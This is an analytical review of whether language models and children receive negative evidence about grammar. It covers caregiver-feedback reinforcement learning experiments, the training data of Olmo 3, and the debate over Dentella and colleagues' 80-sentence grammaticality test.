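Structural alignment helped most, although it does not look like correction. To calculate it, Liu and colleagues label each word with its part of speech and list the pairs of neighbouring labels in the child's utterance and in the reply. The score is

shared pairs / pairs in the longer list

counting each pair only once per list. For example, "I want a dog" contains the pairs pronoun–verb, verb–article and article–noun. If the caregiver answers "You want a dog?", the reply contains the same three, and the score is 3/3, or 1. Now suppose the child says "I want dog" and gets the same answer. The child's pairs are pronoun–verb and verb–noun, only one of which appears in the reply, so the score is 1/3.

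A recast that supplies a missing word scores lower than a repetition of a correct sentence. This can happen even if the caregiver hasn't noticed an error, as with the parent Marcus imagined, who restates things indiscriminately. Liu and colleagues explain their result similarly, arguing that competent speakers tend to reuse well-formed material, so a learner rewarded for being echoed will move towards well-formed sentences. A learner can therefore use a pattern that Marcus regarded as a possible artefact.

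This reward does not help correct "I eated an apple", because the reply "You ate an apple?" has the same parts of speech in the same order and so gets the full score of 1. The small models could hardly have made this error anyway, because they could produce only whole words from a fixed list of at most 5,000, each of which had to occur at least twice in the caregivers' speech. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a learner stops overgeneralizing the past tense.

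Semantic contingency scores an utterance by how close the caregiver's reply is to it in meaning, so it can reward errors that the caregiver recasts. If a child says "I want dog" and the caregiver replies "You want a dog?", the error gets a high score. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the reward made the models less grammatical. One model trained with it produced "he a lion", which a caregiver might well answer with "Yes, he's a lion." The reward also increased the share of content words such as nouns and verbs, so the same reply may encourage a richer vocabulary while reinforcing the grammatical error.

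The weak result for acknowledgments fits what Brown and Hanlon found in real families, where parents approved of true statements whether or not they were grammatical.

### What the idealized reward shows

None of the four natural kinds of feedback reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro. The idealized reward improved scores on both and made the models' own utterances more grammatical. Reinforcement learning can therefore change both the probabilities a small model assigns to sentences and the sentences it generates.

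The idealized reward model had learned from labelled sentences in BLiMP and Zorro, the collections that Liu and colleagues then used as tests. It had much more relevant information than any caregiver provides, so its success is little evidence of how far natural feedback might go with better methods. Still, the small model itself trained on scores for its own utterances, not on the labelled sentences, and its preferences between the test sentences improved. This is reasonable evidence that accurate negative feedback on a learner's own utterances can improve how it handles sentences it did not produce, at least when the feedback targets the rules in the test.

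The comparison also makes it less likely that natural feedback failed because the model's output became less varied. Fine-tuning with rewards tends to reduce variety, which might have damaged the model's wider knowledge of grammar. But the idealized reward produced some of the least varied utterances and still gave the clearest gains on minimal pairs, so loss of variety alone does not prevent improvement.

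### Rewards for being understood

Other researchers have replaced the recorded caregivers with a larger language model. In *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), Xu, Ralston and colleagues first trained a small model on about 725,000 words of speech to infants up to 12 months old. They then had it talk with Google's Gemini, which played the parent and rated how easy each of the small model's utterances was to understand, from 0 to 100. During this training, the small model's utterances became easier to understand and more like those of real children.

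The model's grammar did not improve consistently. On a test that required adding endings or other parts to invented words, such as choosing "wugs" over "wug" after "There are two", it got five of 11 items right before the conversations and four afterwards. Eleven items are too few to detect a modest change, but the reward also did little to favor correct grammar, because Gemini's instructions allowed high ratings for ungrammatical utterances whose meaning was clear.

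Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, defined communicative success more strictly. Their small model had to summarise a passage for a second model, and was rewarded if the second model correctly answered a question about the passage using only the summary. This changed how the small model wrote but did not improve its scores on grammar tests. When the researchers penalised length, the summaries became telegraphic, a style that does little to help a model learn where articles go.

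These results weaken the idea that children acquire adult grammar mainly because they want people to understand them. Many errors do not prevent understanding, so a learner rewarded only for being understood has no reason to correct them. If short messages take less effort, the learner may even have a reason to make such errors.

### The BabyLM interaction track

The BabyLM Challenge has added an interaction track, which Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, describe as a setting where a smaller model learns by interacting with a larger one. For this track, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, then fine-tuned it in six ways.

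Two versions trained on pairs of replies to a caregiver's remark, one suitable and the other a random utterance by a child, to make the suitable reply more likely. The other four versions trained on their own replies, with rewards based on a larger model. A reply scored well if it shared words with the larger model's answer, resembled it in meaning, received a high rating from another model for fluency and relevance, or had a high probability under the larger model.

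Before fine-tuning, the model chose the grammatical sentence in 56.1% of BLiMP pairs. Afterwards, the six versions scored between 55.1% and 56.4%. On Zorro, accuracy fell from 65.5% to between 62.5% and 65.2%. The only clear improvement was on a task that resembled the training, picking the suitable reply over a random one of the same length. The version that learned from real children's replies did this 68.4% of the time, up from 64.3%.

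These models received hardly any negative evidence about grammar, so their results don't show that such evidence is ineffective. The unsuitable replies in the first method were real utterances by children that were wrong only because they were off topic, so a model that learns to avoid them learns about conversation. Most of the other rewards also measured grammar only indirectly. Padovani and colleagues did not search extensively for good training settings, and some of their training runs were unstable.

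The organisers' baseline for the track scored 72.2% on BLiMP and 77.7% on Zorro. It was trained on the full BabyLM collection, which includes books and other writing as well as conversation. The choice of training text may therefore matter far more for these tests than the kinds of interaction researchers have tried so far.

### Trials and demonstrations

An earlier experiment found that interaction can make learning much faster, though it concerned words rather than grammar. In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) gave a small "student" model the first five words or word pieces of a sentence to complete. A fully trained "teacher" model then completed the same sentence. Each completion received a reward based on how advanced it was for the student's stage of training, and the student learned from both. One round of this exercise followed every three rounds of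 ordinary prediction training.

Ma and colleagues counted the training steps it took for a word's surprisal to fall halfway from its highest to its lowest value. For common words in the BabyLM text, this took about 870 steps with prediction alone and about 125 with trials and demonstrations. The advantage was smaller when the researchers averaged over a range of thresholds up to 95% of the fall, with interactive training about 1.7 times as fast.

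Other students trained with only demonstrations or only trials. With demonstrations alone, a student reached the halfway point after about 400 steps. Training only on rewards for the student's own trials is the closest version to learning from pure approval and disapproval, and it helped little. That student took about 790 steps, barely better than prediction, and was slightly slower than prediction by the averaged measure. Demonstrations are positive evidence, and they came from a teacher that had trained for 100,000 steps, so the student benefited from far more training than its own 400 steps.

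The two parts together worked better than either alone, as one would expect if a correct version is most useful just after the learner's own attempt. But the teacher completed the same opening in its own way, perhaps on a different subject, rather than correcting what the student had said. A better test of recasts would have the teacher repeat the student's sentence with only the error changed.

### Why better sentences need not mean better preferences

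So far, caregiver-like feedback has improved the text that models generate but not their scores on minimal pairs. These results can differ even though both depend on the same probabilities, because the share of grammatical sentences in a model's output depends on everything it might generate, while a minimal pair compares just two sentences.

Suppose a model gives "I want a dog" twice the probability of "I want dog". After feedback, it produces fewer sentences about wanting things and more often produces "that is a dog", so both *want* sentences become half as likely. Its output now contains fewer errors with *want*, but only because it uses the verb less. "I want a dog" is still twice as likely as "I want dog", so the model hasn't learned anything about articles.

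A shift of this kind could be large enough to explain the gains. For example, if 60% of a model's utterances follow simple patterns and 90% of those are grammatical, while the other 40% are more complex and only 40% of those are grammatical, then 70% are grammatical overall. If feedback raises the share of simple utterances to 75%, the grammatical share rises to 77.5%, even though the model is no more accurate with either kind. Liu and colleagues found about this much improvement for structural alignment. Their estimates adjust for the length of an utterance but not for its pattern, and a simple sentence can be as long as a complex one.

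The researchers warn that more grammatical output may not reflect new grammatical knowledge, and the examples they print are consistent with this. After fine-tuning for structural alignment, the model produced "he is a turtle", "i am a monkey" and "you are a good boy". It also produced "we are a good boy", which suggests that it had come to rely on one pattern without learning that "we" needs a plural noun. A few examples cannot establish how common such patterns were.

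Even without feedback, one model can also produce more acceptable sentences than another but be worse at preferring grammatical ones. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, trained one model on 10 million words of speech to children and another on the same amount of educational web text. They gave each model openings that children use, such as "I like to play with my". The first model completed 92.8% of them acceptably, and the second completed 44.1%. On BLiMP, the first model scored lower than the second, 63.7% to 68.0%. The gap was much wider on a test of agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, where the first model scored 58.6% and the second 91.0%.

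Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that minimal pairs underestimate what speech to children teaches. This is true if the aim is to produce simple, suitable sentences. But the model trained on web text typically wrote sentences of 15 to 20 words, while the model trained on speech to children kept to short ones. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because a third model trained only on web sentences of up to six words reached just 59.9%. Still, a learner that attempts more will make more mistakes, and the agreement results show that it may know more about some parts of grammar.

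Minimal-pair tests might miss some of what a model learns from feedback. According to Fourtassi, at least 40% of young children's errors involve leaving out a necessary word or ending, as in "Need some milk". BLiMP and Zorro mostly test other things. Reinforcement learning acts on the errors a model makes, so if feedback taught a model to stop dropping subjects and articles, these tests might not detect it. Omissions are also hard to test with minimal pairs, because every word adds to a sentence's surprisal, which gives the shorter, ungrammatical version an advantage.

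The scoring can also miss real learning, because a model gets a point whenever it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, however small the margin. If feedback made "I want a dog" ten times as likely as "I want dog" instead of twice as likely, the percentage of correct choices would stay the same.

These are good reasons not to treat the flat scores as proof that feedback taught the models nothing, but they are not evidence that the models learned from it. The idealized reward raised the same scores, so the tests can detect better grammar when the feedback concerns the rules they cover. For now, the simpler explanation for both results is a change in the model's habits. The other explanation requires the models to have improved in areas of grammar that nobody has tested.

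These experiments give little support to the idea that ordinary feedback makes a learner good at rejecting ungrammatical sentences. Minimal pairs are in one respect an easy test of this ability, because the caregiver-feedback models never had to judge a sentence without a better version beside it. Bazin and colleagues cite the objection, from Leivada and others, that people can do this.

Liu and colleagues propose collecting the errors that children and models actually make and building tests around them. For missing articles, researchers could measure how much feedback changes the probability of "I want a dog" relative to "I want dog", allowing for the difference in length. They could also use nouns that the model had not produced during fine-tuning. If the grammatical version became relatively more probable even with those nouns, the model would have learned something about articles. If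 the probabilities of both versions rose or fell together, feedback would only have changed which topics appear in the model's output.

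## What chat models are told about ungrammatical sentences during training

Commercial chatbots go through a much longer training process than the small models trained on caregiver feedback. In 2025 Dentella and colleagues wrote that humans explicitly instruct models on what is not grammatical during this training. But in 2023 Dentella and colleagues noted that no specific information was available about the training texts of the models they tested, so outsiders cannot check the claim for those models.

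They can check it on Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data for every stage of training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The table shows the main stages for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for ordinary chat. It leaves out a short stage that lets the model handle longer documents, and an earlier round of fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning.

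| Stage | Amount | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens | Web pages, academic documents, code |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Selected web text, maths, code, tasks with answers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.15 million prompts | Example answers to copy |
| Preference tuning | 260,000 pairs | A better and a worse answer to the same prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 172,000 prompts | The model's own answers, scored automatically |

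For this question, the biggest difference between Olmo 3 and ChatGPT is that programs, not people, decided which of two answers was better in Olmo 3's training. Its open data can show what this kind of training contains and what a model could learn from each part, but not what OpenAI's raters did in 2022.

### Errors in ordinary text

Web pages supply 76% of the pretraining text and academic documents another 14%. Nobody marks the errors in these sources, so each occurrence of "eated" is positive evidence for that form, as it would be for any base model.

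The developers influence how many errors the training data contains. They started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed spam, pages in other languages and very repetitive text, among other things, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then scored the remaining pages for quality, using a program trained to distinguish chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from a sample of ordinary web text. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the worst 40% of pages on a topic are removed and the best 5% appear seven times.

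None of these filters targets grammar, but badly written pages probably score lower. Suppose the original pages contain "I ate" a million times and "I eated" a thousand times, and that filtering removes half of the first and nine-tenths of the second. The training data will then contain one error for every 5,000 correct uses instead of one for every 1,000, which strengthens the indirect negative evidence against "eated". But the model isn't trained on the rejected pages or their scores, so it gets no direct negative evidence from them.

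### Asterisks, grammar guides and forum corrections

Some training text labels errors. Linguists put an asterisk in front of ungrammatical examples, grammar guides print "incorrect" beside them, and people on language forums explain to learners what they got wrong. A model trained to predict the next word can learn different things from a label depending on whether it comes before or after the sentence.

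Linguists put an asterisk before an ungrammatical sentence, so a language model can use it when predicting the words that follow. If a collection of text contained 10,000 instances of "I ate", ten of "I eated" without an asterisk and five of "I eated" with one, a model that used the asterisk could learn that "eated" follows "I" about 0.1% of the time in ordinary text and nearly always after an asterisk. A model that ignored the asterisk would count 15 instances of "eated" and put its probability at 0.15%, so the linguists' examples would raise the model's estimate of how often the error occurs.

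The asterisk is also an ambiguous label. It can introduce a footnote or a list item, and people correcting their own typos in online chats put it before the *right* word, as in "*ate". A model has to infer the intended use from the surrounding text.

In the text "'I eated an apple' is ungrammatical", the label follows the sentence it describes. Training on the words of the bad sentence makes them slightly more likely in that context, and training on the label makes "ungrammatical" more likely after a sentence of that kind. Neither directly lowers the probability of "I eated an apple", although both change weights that the model also uses in other contexts. Such text mainly teaches a model what people say about a sentence, so it should help the model judge grammaticality more than it helps the model avoid the error.

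It is unknown how much text of this type Olmo 3 trained on, because Ettinger and colleagues break down the pretraining data by source and topic, not by whether a passage corrects somebody's grammar. ELQA, a set of more than 70,000 questions about English from two online forums, gives a sense of scale (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*). If each question and its answers came to 500 tokens, the set would contain 35 million tokens, equal to about six in every million tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining text. Frank gives roughly 35 million words as the most a child hears by the age of three. A tiny share of the training text can still be a large amount of discussion about language, though many of ELQA's questions concern meaning or word origins rather than grammar.

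A model may not be able to use such discussion even if it has read it. Arčon and colleagues turned a database of 192 features of the world's languages, such as whether adjectives come before nouns, into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o, the best model tested, got 36.7% right, and no model beat always choosing the most common answer for each feature. Accuracy was higher for languages with a larger presence online. Most of the languages are far less documented than English, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model knows English grammar rules, but it suggests that models learn unevenly from explicit descriptions of grammar.

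Researchers could measure how much of the training data labels sentences as ungrammatical. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the training data of OLMo 2, the previous version, stage by stage for an index that supports exact-phrase searches. Counting phrases such as "is ungrammatical" would give a lower limit. To find out whether the labels matter, researchers would have to delete them and train a new model, as Leong and Linzen did with passive sentences. Ettinger and colleagues have released a 150-billion-token sample of the pretraining data for cheaper experiments, and it would be large enough for this one. Researchers could remove the labelled errors from one copy of the sample and the same amount of other writing about language from a second copy, then train a model on each. If labels mainly teach models to judge sentences, the model trained without them should do worse than the other at answering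 questions about grammaticality but about equally well on minimal pairs.

### Tasks with answers

The developers deliberately kept exercises (questions or instructions paired with answers) out of pretraining and introduced them in midtraining. One of the largest sources is FLAN, which restates older language-processing data sets as instructions and contributes 14.8 million documents, or 5% of the midtraining text. Judging whether a sentence is acceptable is a standard language-processing task, so FLAN may well include examples of it, but Ettinger and colleagues report only FLAN's total size. If one FLAN document in a thousand were an example of this task, midtraining would include 14,800 explicit judgments, surely more than any parent gives.

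Supervised fine-tuning uses far fewer examples. FLAN supplies 89,981 of the 2,152,112 prompts, about 4%, and at the same rate only 90 of the FLAN prompts would concern grammaticality. Maths and coding account for 28% of the prompts. Other sets cover safety, science, logic puzzles and the use of software tools, and no set in the mixture is specifically about grammar.

The most likely place to find corrections is WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that supplies 302,406 of the prompts (14%). People often ask chatbots to proofread, so someone might paste in "I eated an apple" and get back "I ate an apple". This has the same form as a recast, except that the person makes the error and the model learns to give the parent's correction. In this kind of training, developers usually train the model only on the answer, so the error in the prompt isn't reinforced. The model gets practice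 at replacing "eated" with "ate", which is useful evidence about grammar even though nobody has corrected the model's own output. The published counts don't show how many conversations include such corrections.

Most of the other example answers are just well-written text, which is positive evidence about grammar. The developers replaced older chatbots' answers with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so much of what Olmo 3 learns to copy is another model's fluent prose.

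Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets are not unusual. Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe for fine-tuning, also combined FLAN and WildChat with other datasets. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024), which describes a model that reused the recipe, gives the total as 939,344 examples.

### What a preference between two answers can teach

In RLHF, the stage that Dentella and colleagues emphasise, the reward model learns from people's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer a number *r*, and for each comparison the training procedure tries to reduce the loss

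−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the person had preferred the other answer, the loss would be 1.17, and training would change the reward model much more.

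The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose the reward is one point for being grammatical plus a score for helpfulness. Two grammatical answers with helpfulness scores of 0.2 and −0.6 then get rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, which differ by 0.8 and give a loss of 0.37. If grammar counted for ten points instead, the rewards would be 10.2 and 9.4, but the difference and the loss would be the same. The comparison therefore gives no information about how much grammar should count. A real reward model does not score grammar and helpfulness separately, so training on such a pair might change its treatment of grammar by accident, but nothing in the pair would push that change in the right direction.

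A comparison between two answers is informative about grammar when one has a grammatical error and the other does not, but it does not identify the error. The rejected answer might contain "eated" along with a wrong date and a rude remark. A sensible rater will also prefer a true answer with a grammatical slip to a fluent false one. The parents in Brown and Hanlon's study similarly approved of true sentences with missing words.

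Olmo 3's developers used a related method that skips the reward model, called direct preference optimization. For each answer, let Δ be the amount by which its log-probability per token has risen since the start of this stage. The loss is then

−log σ(5 × (Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected))

At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer has gained 0.05 and the rejected one has lost 0.05, the loss falls to 0.47. This training comes closer to direct negative evidence than anything in the earlier stages, because it can make a particular string of words less likely without waiting for another string to appear in its place. But it applies to the whole rejected answer, so if one word in 200 is "eated", it also makes the other 199 less likely relative to the preferred answer.

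For many pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, without checking which answer was better. For others, GPT-4.1 rated four answers from a range of models, and the best and worst became a pair. The smaller models may make more grammatical mistakes, in which case these pairs contain some negative evidence. The data are public, so anyone could run a grammar checker on the preferred and rejected answers and count the errors in each.

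An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues shows how much preference training depends on the difference between the answers. They first tried to improve on their older preference data by using stronger models to write the answers and a stronger model to rate them. The average score on a set of benchmarks was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 they got with the old data. They suspected that the answers had all become too good to differ in any useful way. When they made sure to include answers from weak models, the score rose to 56.3, and when they also always used the worst answer as the rejected one, it rose to 57.4. The benchmarks measure skills such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, but the same logic applies to grammar, because a model can learn little about it from pairs of fluent answers.

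Models can also learn from unintended differences between preferred and rejected answers. Preferred answers tended to be longer, and models trained on them became wordier, so for chat the developers kept only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. A model could in principle learn grammar in the same way, if the preferred answer was the more grammatical one often enough.

*Tülu 3* (2024) reports a similar preference stage that reused 116,355 prompts from supervised fine-tuning. In most of the answer pairs for these prompts, the answers came from models other than the one being trained. This also differs from a child's experience, since parents respond to what their child has just said.

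### Automatic scores

In the last stage of training, Olmo 3 writes its own answers and gets a score for each. About 71% of the prompts are maths problems, coding problems or instructions with conditions that a program can check. A maths answer scores 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so "The answer are 12" gets the same score as "The answer is 12". For code, the score depends on whether the program passes its tests.

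The other 29% are general chat prompts, for which another language model acts as judge. Its instructions list "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, appropriate level of detail" and whether the answer does what the user asked, but not grammar. A judge might mark down a badly written answer anyway, and Ettinger and colleagues credit the judge with keeping the model's chat answers well formed. Their evidence is that a model trained only on checkable instructions did worse on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers a judge prefers, while a model trained on the full mixture did not. This suggests that the judge preserved the general quality of the answers, and grammar is at most part of that quality.

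The model gets only a weak signal about grammar at this stage, and for most prompts it gets none. The small models in the caregiver experiments probably got more useful information per utterance from a predicted "what?".

### Corrections in conversation

People can also correct a chatbot while using it. If someone writes "we say *ate*, not *eated*", the correction becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next answer, which probably makes "ate" more likely for the rest of the conversation. The model's weights don't change, so a new conversation starts without the correction unless the product has saved a note of it, which is then added to the model's input as text.

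A correction has a lasting effect on a chat model only if the developer later trains on the conversation. This can happen, since Olmo 3 trained on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. But for the correction to teach grammar, the chatbot must make a grammatical error, the user must notice and object, the exchange must survive filtering, and the developer must use it in a way that makes the original error less likely. Training a model to apologise and use the correct form in its next reply teaches it how to respond to a correction, but may not stop it making the error in the first place.

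Some of the pairs in Olmo 3's preference data are longer conversations that the developers generated with language models. The two versions of each conversation differ only in the final reply. If an earlier reply contained "eated" and the simulated user corrected it, training would compare two replies to the correction and would not penalize the earlier error.

### ChatGPT's account of its own training

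Dentella and colleagues quoted a July 2023 reply from ChatGPT-3.5 as evidence. Besides mentioning correct and incorrect sentences, the reply included claims that the data was carefully curated to cover common mistakes and that seeing both kinds of sentence helped the model understand the rules of grammar.

Such a reply is not a record of training, and a chatbot's developers may have shaped it deliberately. For example, the data for Olmo 3's reasoning version include 290 prompts about the model's identity. The developers also removed training examples in which a chatbot named another company as its maker or gave a date for the end of its knowledge, because a model that has learned from other models' answers might otherwise repeat their descriptions of themselves. Olmo 3's statements about its origins therefore depend on which examples its developers chose and removed, and could be wrong about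 any stage of training that the chosen examples don't cover.

The claim about careful curation matters most to the argument, but the reply is weaker evidence for it than for any of the other claims. Developers do curate their data, but Olmo 3's developers curated theirs for quality, topic, safety and benchmark performance. If OpenAI assembled a collection of common grammatical mistakes for ChatGPT-3.5, a document from OpenAI could confirm it.

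Dentella and colleagues also cite a 2022 OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback. All sides agree that people rated answers, but they dispute whether grammar affected the ratings often enough to matter. The quoted ChatGPT reply contains no mention of ratings.

A more defensible version of the claim is that models have access to direct negative evidence that young children lack. Models train on a vast amount of text, some of which states explicitly that particular sentences are wrong, while most children learn to talk before they can read such text. This evidence is scattered among trillions of other words and comes mainly from what people happen to have written, though some may come from exercises in datasets like FLAN. It is not feedback on the model's own sentences, as a teacher's corrections would be.

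### Grammar before and after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning supplied much usable negative evidence about grammar, chat models should prefer grammatical sentences more reliably than their base models do. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, using 42 models and more than 128,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages. They created each pair by taking a sentence from a collection that linguists had already analysed, then automatically changing the form of a verb or participle so that it no longer agreed with its subject, as in "The boys walks".

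Jumelet and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered models' scores by an average of 3.3 percentage points, after allowing for size and model family. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the three large models whose scores they report both before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | All languages, base | All languages, fine-tuned | English, base | English, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
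| Llama3 70B | 90.2 | 89.3 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| Gemma3 27B | 90.2 | 85.8 | 98.6 | 96.0 |
| OLMo2 32B | 82.7 | 81.5 | 99.5 | 99.1 |

The English results matter most here, because Dentella and colleagues tested English. The base models chose correctly in about 99% of pairs, so they had learned what they needed about English agreement from text, before any fine-tuning. That left fine-tuning almost nothing to improve, but it might still help with harder constructions, such as the sentences with several nested clauses that Dentella and colleagues tested.

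The decline has several possible causes. Fine-tuning trains a model to answer people, so it may give odd probabilities to a sentence outside a conversation. Jumelet and colleagues presented the sentences to the Gemma models in different chat formats, but this did not help. Fine-tuning data may also contain little text in most of the 101 languages, so that a model loses some of what it had learned about them. Neither explanation requires the model to have received misleading evidence about grammar.

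Another comparison in the same study suggests that grammatical knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. EuroLLM's developers pretrained it on 35 mostly European languages, and it significantly outperformed a Llama model of similar size in 19 of the 32 languages that the test covered. Aya's developers instead focused on 23 languages during fine-tuning, and their model did better than Llama in only eight of 18. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best, and Jumelet and colleagues call for experiments that control the training data more closely.

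All these scores are based on probabilities. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to understand questions and answer them directly. It could therefore make a model better at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, even if the model's preference for the grammatical version stayed the same or weakened a little. It could equally make the model too ready to say "yes".

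## The 80-sentence grammaticality test and the dispute over it

In 2023, Dentella and colleagues asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical, and the answers were mostly "yes". This result supports the last of the four claims in the argument about negative evidence, that models fail to reject ungrammatical sentences. All three models are now long out of date, and a newer one did much better on half of the same material later that year. But researchers still disagree about what such a test measures, which affects how to interpret newer results.

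### What the models and the people did

Dentella and colleagues chose eight grammatical phenomena and used five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. The table illustrates the errors with invented or shortened examples because many of the real sentences are long.

| Phenomenon | Ungrammatical example | The error |
|---|---|---|
| Plural attraction | "The key to the cabinets are rusty" | The verb agrees with the nearer noun |
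| Anaphora | "The foreman who supervised the miners saved themselves" | "Themselves" refers to one man |
| Center embedding | "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant hired was stolen" | "The athlete" has no verb |
| Comparatives | "More couples had a second child than Sandra's sister did" | One person cannot be compared with a number of couples |
| Intrusive resumption | "This is the student who the teacher praised him" | "Him" fills a place that English leaves empty |
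| Negative polarity | "The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism" | "No" is in the wrong clause to allow "ever" |
| Adjective order | "A wooden big table" | Material comes before size |
| Adverb order | "Gary still perhaps drives to work" | "Still" comes before "perhaps" |

Between November 2022 and February 2023, the researchers asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They asked each model about each sentence ten times, in random order, which gave 800 answers per model. The models were ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which the researchers call davinci2 and davinci3.

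Eighty people answered the same question by pressing C for correct or N for not correct. They scored well above chance on both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their accuracy did not differ reliably from the models' on the grammatical sentences, but it was far higher on the ungrammatical ones. The models were right 57.2% of the time overall, and plural attraction was the only phenomenon on which they beat chance at spotting errors. On center embedding they were at chance even for grammatical sentences, despite their tendency to answer "yes".

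The people had an advantage, however. Apart from some simple attention checks, each person saw sentences of only one type. They saw the same ten sentences ten times, half of them grammatical and half ungrammatical, which makes it easier to notice what separates the two groups. Their accuracy rose with repetition. The models got all 80 sentences in one shuffled pool, so the comparison would have been closer if each person had seen a mixture of all eight types.

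Dentella and colleagues also measured how consistent the answers were. On average, a model gave its less common answer to a sentence 1.84 times in ten. When davinci2 judged ungrammatical sentences, one answer did not reliably predict the next. People were more consistent on ungrammatical sentences.

Some of this wavering occurs because chatbots are normally set to pick each word at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. If "yes" has probability *p*, two successive answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9. A program that always picked the more likely answer would never waver. Dentella and colleagues approximated this by counting only the more frequent answer to each sentence, which raised the share of "yes" answers from 74.7% to 85.0%, so the randomness had hidden some of the bias toward "yes".

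### Telling a yes-bias from ignorance of grammar

A model that always says "yes" scores 50% on this test, and so does one that flips a coin. To tell such cases apart, we need the hit rate H, the share of grammatical sentences that a model accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of ungrammatical sentences that it accepts. Since half the sentences are grammatical,

accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

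share of "yes" answers = (H + F) / 2

Adding and subtracting these gives

H = accuracy + share of "yes" − 0.5

F = share of "yes" − accuracy + 0.5

Dentella and colleagues report the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers for each model, from which the other two columns follow.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
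| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

Davinci3 was very accurate on grammatical sentences and very inaccurate on ungrammatical ones, mainly because it answered "yes" more often than davinci2. It accepted about 26 percentage points more of the grammatical sentences and about 33 points more of the ungrammatical ones. All three models accepted grammatical sentences somewhat more often than ungrammatical ones, so they could distinguish the two to some extent.

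Psychologists often measure this sensitivity with *d*′, which converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to positions on a bell curve and subtracts the false-alarm position from the hit position. The conversion gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A *d*′ of 0 means no sensitivity. On these figures, *d*′ is about 0.47 for davinci2, 0.64 for davinci3 and 0.45 for ChatGPT. Davinci3 has the lowest accuracy but the highest *d*′, so it would be unwise to rank the models.

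According to Dentella and colleagues, davinci3 was davinci2 with RLHF added. It rejected fewer bad sentences than davinci2, though one might expect it to reject more if RLHF supplied useful negative evidence about grammar. But this is not a clean test of RLHF. ChatGPT had also gone through RLHF and answered "yes" less often than davinci3, so RLHF alone does not determine the size of the bias toward "yes". Outsiders also don't know what else OpenAI changed between versions, and human ratings of answers may have little to do with grammar. A clean test would apply RLHF to two copies of one model, include comparisons that involve grammatical errors for only one of them, and ask both the same questions.

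Dentella and colleagues suggest that the bias could come from a default answer for unclear cases or from training text that is mostly grammatical English, but they call both explanations speculation.

### Sentence pairs and a different instruction

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. To test its grammar alone, they paired each of the 80 sentences with one they wrote to differ only in the grammatical feature at issue. They checked whether davinci2 and davinci3 gave the grammatical sentence in each pair the higher probability.

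Both models had perfect or near-perfect scores on every phenomenon except center embedding. They therefore reliably distinguished good sentences from bad in pairs, though they could barely do so when asked. People were also more likely to accept a sentence the lower its surprisal was relative to its partner's, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

People also did badly on center embedding, scoring 47.1%, slightly below chance. The models may have scored badly partly because the ungrammatical sentences in this group lack a verb, and summed surprisal favours shorter sentences.

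Their second objection is that the answer key may count some acceptable sentences as wrong. On the anaphora sentences, the participants fell into two groups, one that followed the key and one that accepted every sentence. Dentella and colleagues attribute people's errors mainly to lapses such as tiredness, but tiredness is unlikely to produce two such distinct groups. More likely, some English speakers use "themselves" for one person. Also, 43% of participants' answers accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key counts as wrong. If nearly half of native speakers' answers go against a label, the label may describe a preference in careful writing.

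Finally, Hu and colleagues noticed that people and models had received different instructions. People had to choose between two keys, while the models could write anything. When they gave the models the wording people had seen, including the instruction to respond with C or N, the yes-bias disappeared in every model tested except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still performed near chance, but the answers of two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, matched the answer key more often than people's did.

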